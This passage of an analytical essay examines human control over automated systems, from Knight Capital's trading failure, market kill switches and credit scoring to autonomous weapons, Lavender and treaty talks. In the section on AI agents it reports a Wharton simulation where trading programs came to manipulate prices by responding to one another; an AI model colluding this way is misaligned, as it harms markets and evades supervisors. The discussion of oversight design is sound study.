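After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up. Their main monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

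Speed made the failure expensive, but it wasn't the main reason people failed to stop it. They had time to disconnect the system, but they lacked the information to see what was wrong and had no instructions about when to disconnect it. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on this.

A rough calculation shows what such guidance might be. Suppose it takes five minutes to find out whether a strange position is an error, a real error costs $10 million a minute, and disconnecting unnecessarily loses $1 million of business. Checking first then risks $50 million to save $1 million, so staff should disconnect at once if they think the chance of an error is above about 2%. Few people would do that on their own initiative, with their manager watching and customers on the phone. A firm has to tell them in advance to disconnect in such cases, and that it won't punish a false alarm.

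A machine could have acted even sooner. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At their average rate of growth, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

### Where the human decision went

Regulators have responded mainly by requiring people to make decisions in advance. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block duplicate orders, obvious errors and any order that would take the firm past a preset limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but it mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the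 rule (SEC 2013).

European Union rules that took effect in 2018 are more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Staff must watch the trading as it happens and receive alerts within five seconds. At Knight's rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000. The rules also target programs like Power Peg by requiring a firm to limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself before the system shuts down. Only a designated member of staff can then restart it.

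| Control | People decide beforehand | The machine does | People decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and capital limits | How much the firm can risk | Blocks orders over the limit | Whether to change the limit |
| Kill switch | When staff should use it | Cancels open orders when triggered | When to trade again |
| Repetition limit | How often a strategy may run | Shuts the system down | Whether to restart it |
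| Circuit breaker | How far prices may fall | Halts the whole market | What to buy or sell on reopening |

Exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading for everyone at once. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. The 7% halt happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a fund manager to call a colleague and change her mind. But a badly chosen limit can cause the panic it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the next limit stopped trading, and regulators suspended the system after four days.

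### Control, or something instead of it?

These arrangements are arguably an improvement on human approval. A trader who looks at an order for a second and clicks "yes" has only nominal control. The people who set a capital limit can take a week to decide how much the firm can afford to lose, which is a question they understand. The limit then applies to the four-millionth order as strictly as to the first. Bainbridge's objection that companies ask people to check a machine they can't follow is much weaker here, because nobody has to follow the machine.

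But the fund company's 9% rule was also a limit people had set beforehand. It was meant to keep the sale in proportion to the market, and it failed because nobody had considered what would happen if volume no longer indicated willing buyers. When people decide early, they have more time but know less about the situation in which their decision will apply. Schmitt and Thurnher admitted the same problem for weapons whose limits go out of date.

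Limits also miss some failures altogether. A capital limit would control a firm's losses, but it would not stop a program that made steady profits by misleading other traders.

Even if each firm can control its own trading, that doesn't guarantee control of the market. On 6 May many firms used their safeguards as intended, which left nobody to buy. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but it can't make firms trade when the pause ends.

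So preset limits are a real form of human control if somebody chose them for a reason, would notice if the reason no longer held, and has the authority to change them. They control how much damage a program can do, but they don't make its individual decisions anyone's own. That probably matters little in share trading, where an order for 100 shares is too minor to deserve a hearing.

### AI agents

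Unlike the programs of 2010, newer AI agents can plan several steps and choose how to pursue a goal, so it is harder to foresee what a limit has to prevent. British regulators surveyed the use of these agents for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had agents in use. 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for some actions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents do sensitive things such as executing trades within the next year.

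Another survey seems to contradict this. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, or about 58% of all the firms. Much of the difference may come from how the surveys define autonomy. An agent that pays invoices below £500 without asking anyone is autonomous in one sense, but in the British survey it would presumably count as acting within predefined rules.

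Big trading firms are cautious too. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades by itself. But *Ultrafast Extreme Events* describes today's trading as almost purely mechanical, so a person can't be approving every order in the market. Firms seem to trust old programs that follow rules the firms wrote more than new ones that work out their own. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (2026), traders say that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in thinking so, but their employers appear to agree for now.

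There are reasons for the caution besides runaway orders. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school in which trading programs that never communicated gradually came to manipulate prices just by responding to one another. Each order could be small and within every limit, so a supervisor would have to study the pattern over weeks to see anything wrong, and even then might find it hard to tell which program had started it. Many firms would also struggle to examine the systems they use, because they buy them from suppliers. Only 24% of firms in the British survey said they understood their suppliers' AI in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

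Another danger is that many agents will act alike. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gives the example of an agent that moves a customer's idle cash into a better-paying account. This is useful for one customer, but if millions of agents reacted to the same news by moving money on the same morning, a sound bank could run short of cash before its managers had met. The Bank of England's financial stability committee warned in November 2026 that autonomous AI could increase such pressures, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

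The economist Jon Danielsson made a more general version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets*. He thinks AI is well suited to managing a single bank's everyday risks, but that banks using similar systems will make similar mistakes. He expects ordinary days to become calmer and crises worse. He also thought that AI can't reason about events it has never seen, which is a weaker argument now than when he made it. His point about similarity applies even to brilliant systems, because they can still all reach the same conclusion and try to sell at once.

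British policy is fairly clear about who has to answer for an AI agent. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms using agents, and their senior managers, keep all their regulatory obligations. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) adds that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale.

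This closes the responsibility gap by law, which is reasonable in finance because most of the harm is lost money that a firm can repay. But a manager can be responsible, as Knight's chief executive was, without being able to foresee or stop what the agent does. The rule works only if it frightens managers into finding out how their agents behave, and the survey's figures on suppliers suggest that many have made little progress.

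### Credit scores

A bank can't use the need for speed as an excuse to leave people out of lending decisions, because the applicant can wait until tomorrow and a clerk can read her file in ten minutes. European law is accordingly stricter about these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Companies that rely on the contract or consent exception must still let people ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

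The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an agency can calculate a score and send it to a bank, where a clerk presses the button. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, took roughly this position when a person turned down by a lender asked how it had calculated their score. It explained its method in general terms, kept the details secret and said that lenders made the decisions.

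The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a loan. The judges reasoned that otherwise an applicant would have rights against both the bank and SCHUFA but still get no explanation. The bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain because it hadn't decided anything.

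Whether a person was in the loop here depends on which loop is meant. A person was involved in the loan, but the outcome hardly ever depended on her. The court found that the decision was made earlier, in another company's computer. Trading regulators accept this arrangement as long as somebody makes the earlier decision carefully, but Article 22 makes companies justify it when it decides something important about an individual.

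"Draws strongly" is vague, and a high rate of agreement with a score doesn't show whether people are relying on it. Suppose that clerks at two banks both refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Clerks at the first bank read each file and usually find unpaid debts, while clerks at the second read only the score. Only the first bank's clerks would have decided differently if the score had been wrong. A right to human intervention gives an applicant the chance to tell somebody that the unpaid debt belongs to a man with the same name. It doesn't guarantee a better decision, since the clerk who reconsiders the case may be less accurate than the score. Asaro thought that arguments like his about due process might extend beyond weapons, so he would presumably approve of this right.

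### Software for managers

Danielsson imagined that a bank's AI might one day set traders' limits and "recommend who gets fired". Bridgewater Associates, for years the world's largest hedge fund, planned something similar. Its founder, Ray Dalio, had written several hundred principles for work and life and wanted staff to use them to make decisions. Employees rated one another on tablets, often during meetings, and the ratings fed into profiles of their strengths and weaknesses.

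In December 2016 Rob Copeland and Bradley Hope reported in The Wall Street Journal that Bridgewater was building software to turn the principles into instructions. David Ferrucci, who had led the development of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, ran the team. According to the newspaper, Dalio wanted the system to make three quarters of the firm's management decisions within five years, and one person familiar with the project compared it to turning Dalio's brain into a computer. Dalio called the newspaper's portrayal of Bridgewater distorted. There is no good public evidence that the software ever came close to that share of decisions, so the case is mainly evidence of what the firm intended.

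The ambition fits the component thesis unusually well. The aim came from outside the managers, and their emotions and blind spots counted as faults for the system to correct. In one respect it fits better than most of the critics' own examples, because the will was clearly Dalio's and the principles were his views. Heidegger's will to will, by contrast, has no owner, and Marx's capitalist is replaceable. Dalio gave up control of the firm in 2022, and whatever remained after that, such as the need to earn money for clients, came with the business.

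Bridgewater's managers are not very sympathetic victims. They were well paid, many had chosen the firm because of its culture, and most could have found other work. Dalio could also plausibly say that people make better decisions when they know their weaknesses. Still, a manager who follows the software's advice on whom to promote is in an odd position, because she was hired for her judgment but is assessed by how closely it matches someone else's. Her disagreement with the system can count as evidence about her. Unlike the trading limits that would have stopped Knight's machine from doing what nobody wanted, software like this would stop a person from doing what she thinks is right, even though she has time to decide for herself.

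### Tests that would help

Experiments could settle much of the argument about human intervention. A firm could run a copy of its trading system on recorded market data, insert faults at random, and compare automatic limits alone with limits plus a member of staff who can stop all trading. It would count the money lost before each stop and the number of needless stops. If staff add nothing to well-designed limits, the requirement to have them watching is mostly symbolic. If they catch faults that the limits miss, such as a slow drift into manipulation, the firm will know what to ask them to look for. The drills would need to be unannounced, because Knight's staff weren't expecting a failure on the morning of 1 August.

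Whole markets are harder to test. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations focused on whether AI agents herd, meaning they all buy or sell together. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, mentioned the work in an April 2026 letter rejecting Parliament's charge of a "wait and see" approach. Simulations like these could compare a pause of five seconds with one of 15 minutes, and trading that restarts automatically with trading that waits for people. But the results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms later use. Researchers can also study real halts, comparing shares that fell just far enough to trigger a pause with shares that fell slightly less, to see which recovered better.

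A regulator could run the test cheaply for credit decisions by giving a bank's clerks realistic files, some in which it had changed only the score and others in which it had changed only the evidence about the applicant's income and debts. If the clerks' decisions follow the score and ignore the evidence, the score determines the outcome, whatever role the bank's procedures give the clerks.

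## Who answers for a killing that no person chose? Evidence from weapons

When a trading program goes wrong, an exchange can cancel trades and a firm can compensate its customers. Neither remedy helps someone a weapon has killed, so in war it matters much more whether a person chose the outcome. Armed forces have had weapons that can fire by themselves since about 1980, mostly for use against missiles and radars. Some of the best-documented deaths involving these weapons date from 2003, when the software was much simpler than today's and trained crews were watching it.

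### Three automatic weapons

The US Navy's Phalanx is a gun with its own radar that defends a ship against missiles that have got past other defences. In automatic mode it searches the sky, picks out threats, fires up to 75 rounds a second and checks whether it has hit. A sailor can order it to stop, so the human is on the loop, but has little time to intervene when a missile is seconds away.

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can set it to recommend targets and wait for someone to fire (a human in the loop), or to fire by itself unless someone stops it (a human on the loop).

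Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead, circles over an area for hours and dives at any radar whose signal matches its list. The operator chooses the area and the kinds of radar but doesn't know which radar it will find. After launch, the original version attacks without further input from the operator, which puts the human out of the loop. Harpy also can't distinguish a radar in open desert from the same radar beside a hospital, so the patients' safety depends on how carefully the operator chose the area.

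People choose the goal and the category of target for all three. The differences come later:

| | Who or what picks the individual target | Can a person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, waiting for approval | The crew, on the computer's advice | Yes |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer | Yes, for a short time |
| Phalanx, automatic | The gun's computer | Yes, for a short time |
| Harpy | The drone's computer | No |

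Fault can be easy to assign even when a machine picked the target. In a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* used its Phalanx gun against a target that an American aircraft was towing. The gun shot down the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

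### The Patriot deaths of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little information beyond what was on their own screen. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence.

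Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). The computer had falsely detected an incoming missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

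A human was in the loop when the Tornado's crew were killed. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and hardly any information besides the machine's output, so their control was close to nominal. When White was killed, humans were on the loop, but the people present didn't realise that they were making the decision.

The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This was dangerous because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign's first 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. Wrongly firing at just one flight in 20,000 would have been enough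 to bring down two aircraft, the number that Patriot crews did shoot down. The system's settings were suited to a massive missile attack and made much less sense in these conditions. The board wanted operators to be more involved.

### Twenty seconds per name

Israel's Lavender is a computer program, not a weapon. It rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to an investigation by Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers checked a few hundred names by hand and found about 10% of them wrong. The army then approved the list for general use.

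One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one person could check 37,000 names in about 205 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, although the army did not attack everyone listed. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had been given his militant brother's phone.

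The officers also described decisions that people had made in advance. They said the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, and often bombed these men at home with unguided bombs. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested a limit of one civilian death for destroying a tank. If the officers' account is right, people decided to accept the deaths of a target's family, even if Lavender sometimes flagged the wrong man.

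The army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The two accounts are partly compatible, because officers can spend 20 seconds on a check that the rules say must be independent. But Abraham's sources were anonymous and no outsider has published the army's records, so the review times and the error rate remain credible allegations. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, lists Lavender among several systems Israel used in Gaza. Another was Habsora, which reportedly recommended buildings to bomb faster than any team of analysts could.

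One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Arkin had hoped that machines without anger would kill fewer civilians, but in the officer's account the machine's lack of emotion made it easier for people to approve the killing.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was fleeing, and two men aged 41 and 48.

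Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in The New York Times, that no pilot was flying the drone. Operators had programmed it to travel to a gas station. Once it got close, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said its makers had trained it in virtual reality. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher in Washington, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

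Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was sending radio signals. Such drones had cameras but no antennas, and each carried an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said this drone's computer was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used to navigate and the kinds of target it had learned to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The case that this drone was autonomous therefore rests mainly on statements by Ukrainian officials and experts. The missing antennas make it fairly convincing, since nobody can steer a drone that can't receive a signal unless it trails a cable.

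If this account is right, the decisions were divided as follows:

| Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Try out the drones on a city | Russian commanders |
| Train the software to recognise propane tanks | Its developers |
| Send this drone to this gas station | Its operators |
| Build it so that nobody could call it back | Its designers, and whoever accepted the design |
| Pick a tank | Probably the software |
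| Hit the wall | Nobody, since this was a steering failure |
| Kill these three people | Nobody |

The step that made the drone autonomous may not have caused the deaths. The drone never reached a tank, and one with the same steering but fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. If the software had worked, the drone might have set off the propane and killed more people.

The drone had no human pilot who could have seen the wall, or a woman running, and steered away. But a human decision protects people only if the person making it wants to spare them. A United Nations commission found in 2025 that Russian drone pilots in the neighbouring Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians.

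### A test near Bakhmut

Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers in a 2024 test near Bakhmut. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece that cites New Scientist, describes ten drones striking a field and killing at least two combatants. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the area an operator selects, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

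A manufacturer has a reason to advertise that his product works, so other evidence would be useful. This also may not have been the first such killing. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but didn't say whether the drones had killed anyone that way.

Taken at face value, Kokhanovskyy's remark describes a very predictable weapon. Whoever launches it expects everyone in the field to die, including a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. The person launching it may not have considered anyone in particular, which is Asaro's objection, but can't claim to be surprised by the deaths.

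### Who gets the blame

A responsibility gap requires a harm that nobody chose or could have foreseen, and none of these cases fits that well. In Zaporizhzhia, people sent explosives to a gas station in a city, where civilians are normally present. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies, though a gas station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army. The Israeli officers, by their own account, knew roughly how often the list was wrong.

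White's death comes closest to a killing that no person chose. According to Scharre, nobody decided to fire, and the officer who readied the launchers believed a missile was coming. But people had left the system in automatic mode while friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, and they could have known that this was risky. People were to blame, but the fault was spread so thinly that each person's share looks like an ordinary mistake.

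When no person chose a killing, organisations may blame whoever was closest to it. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person likewise absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over what the technology did, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

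In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests and supervised its drivers poorly. Bainbridge's work on automation also gave reason to expect that someone watching a car that rarely fails would stop paying attention.

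An officer with 20 seconds for each name is in a similar position. If a strike kills the wrong family, the records will show that she approved it, but not that her commanders set the pace. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no such reviewer, so investigators assigning blame must start with the people who planned, designed and launched the attack. Those people had more control over it than a hurried reviewer would have had. Removing a reviewer with only nominal control could therefore make responsibility clearer, provided that somebody investigates the others involved.

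Schmitt and Thurnher hold that commanders already answer for the weapons they send out. Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises several objections. The first is that nobody may be able to find out what a drone saw if it was flying behind enemy lines without a radio link. This is a real difficulty, but the drones in Zaporizhzhia suggest that it is not always worse than with human pilots. Investigators could examine the computer's images and code, which they can't do with a pilot's memory. An army that wanted to be accountable could make its drones keep records that survive a crash, though it would not recover all of them.

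His next objection is that international criminal law requires intent. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that a person meant to cause the harm or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. An officer who was only reckless may therefore escape conviction. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and a new treaty could adopt the same standard for autonomous weapons.

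He also objects that the companies building the systems escape responsibility. A developer who trains software to attack propane tanks has made an important choice, but Nvidia sells its minicomputers to students and start-ups and says it does not sell them in Russia. A rule on liability would have to distinguish between the developer and Nvidia.

Even under a perfect law, these three deaths might not have led to a trial. The International Criminal Court can hear cases about crimes in Ukraine, but Russia rejects its authority and is unlikely to hand over its officers. It would be just as unlikely to do so if a pilot had flown the drone.

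### Weapons that can see

Some experts whom Kramer describes think future weapons should have to contain AI, because an artillery shell hits whatever is where it lands, while a weapon that can recognise its target might avoid a mistake. The US government made a similar case in a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of such weapons.

This claim is plausible for shells. Suppose an army fires 100 shells at places its officers have chosen, and civilians have wandered into ten of those places. If the shells could recognise people and turned aside in eight of those ten cases, civilians would be in danger twice instead of ten times. Some shells would also turn aside needlessly, but the army could fire again.

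But the software in this example can only call off an attack that a person has already chosen. The argument is much weaker for software that chooses the target, because it can also mistakenly attack a place that no officer had in mind. The Zaporizhzhia drone could apparently recognise propane tanks, but there is no sign that it could recognise people and spare them.

A fair comparison would also set drones that choose their own targets against drones with "last mile" guidance. Many drones in Ukraine work this way. A pilot selects the target and software steers the last stretch, so the drone can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link nearby. Where an army can use this guidance, letting the drone choose the target instead adds little protection for civilians, though it may add a lot for pilots, who have become prime targets.

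Cheap drones that need no pilots may also lead to more attacks. If a new weapon halved the civilian deaths in each attack but armies made three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

### The American rules

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The January 2023 version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, contrary to some news reports, the directive does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets. It also does not require anyone to control them by hand, but they must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, and judgment about when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough.

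The directive has more to say about preparation:

- Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator.
- If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must go through testing again.
- Operators must have training in what the weapon can and can't do, and controls they can readily understand.
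- Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three before anyone uses it in the field.

These rules resemble the limits on trading programs in that people make most of the decisions beforehand. They would also make a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia hard to approve. Without an antenna, it could not request instructions from an operator, so it would have to detect when an attack was going wrong and break it off by itself.

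The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review if there is an urgent military need, although the department must tell Congress. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, such as Phalanx, don't need that review at all. The directive also doesn't cover mines or cyberweapons. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so a missile aimed at a name from a list like Lavender's would qualify, however little the operator knew about that person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how soldiers use them. An urgent order could remove such a restriction without any change to the hardware.

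The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews thereafter. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force (Gallego 2026). The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department met its September deadline. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the old version worked. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applied the directive to particular weapons.

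### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive does. It did not allow the US military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed both limits, and that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

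The department labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while the case continued. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled who should decide what a military AI may do. By the middle of the year, a Senate committee had also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

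The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But a standard of "any lawful use" forbids only what the law forbids, and neither the directive nor existing treaties require a person to choose each target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Even someone who agrees with him could be uneasy about relying on suppliers for such limits, since a different supplier might accept the contract.

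The disputed use of AI may be less urgent than what armies already do with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, through a system called Maven. The group thinks the spread of modern AI into many kinds of military work is a more pressing problem than autonomy. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not apply to a program that suggests targets to a hurried officer.

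### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of experts agreed on what an instrument about autonomous weapons might contain. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

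Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the definition is broader without those words. He doesn't consider this necessarily a flaw, but it could matter a good deal. In a network of sensors and weapons, any sensor that could help find a target might count as part of an autonomous weapon, and a state might then have to give it a legal review. The definition is also narrow in one respect, because it excludes weapons whose targets a person approves. It covers the Zaporizhzhia drone, and it would cover Harpy when its strike on a radar kills the operators. But it leaves out a bomb that an officer approved after spending 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, although her control over who died may have been only nominal.

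The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the rest of the text for a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text requires human judgment and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law, says users must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and includes measures on responsibility. Countries already read it differently. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, programming a drone to attack tanks at a particular gas station might count as enough control.

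Austria complained that a few delegations had made important deletions at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch agreed that the report did not fully reflect the progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The convention's review conference took up that question in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and continued into the early hours of the 21st. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. Løvold (2026), a treaty supporter, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed overnight. In the draft at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia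 reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. States will not decide whether it will be binding until it is finished. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC 2026). Switzerland is right that writing a text is a more definite task than the earlier discussions. But the United States prefers voluntary norms and Russia says existing law is enough, and either could refuse the result in 2028.

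Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, but it still greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, partly because many armies found they could do without them. Armies may be less willing to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radios.

### Evidence that would help

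Some of these disagreements are about facts that armies already have. Israel should have records of how long officers spent on each name, how often they rejected one and what they looked at first. An independent examiner with those records could largely settle the dispute between Abraham's sources and the army. Ukraine could let outside specialists examine the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone, since its own officials have supplied most of the account so far.

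An army could test whether weapons that can see are safer by setting up mock targets, some with civilian dummies nearby, and attacking them with unguided shells, piloted drones, drones that steer themselves only on the last stretch, weapons that can only call off an attack, and drones that choose their own targets. It should run the trials with and without jamming, and count the civilian dummies hit and the lawful targets missed. The people who place the dummies should try to fool the weapons, as a real enemy would, and the army should publish the failures.

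Armies could also use exercises to test, before anyone dies, whether someone can fairly be held responsible for a weapon's mistakes. Before each mock attack, the officer in charge would write down what the weapon might do wrong and which of those risks she accepts. Afterwards, military lawyers who had not seen the plan would investigate the mistakes and say whom they could fairly blame. If they nearly always found somebody who knew of the risk and could have refused it, the responsibility gap would be rare in practice. If they kept finding errors that no careful officer could have expected, that would support Sparrow's objection. If they mostly blamed the most junior person present, the army would have found a moral crumple zone.

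## Is there a will above the people, and does serving it wrong them?

A junior officer who takes the blame for a machine's mistake might reasonably ask whose purpose she was serving. Some critics of automation would answer that she was serving a superior will. Marx tied this will to the ownership of capital, while Heidegger thought nobody owned it. The component thesis depends on some version of it, since a process can't have aims that differ from people's unless it has aims. But even if such a will exists, serving it may not wrong the officer, just as serving a hospital's purposes usually doesn't wrong a nurse.

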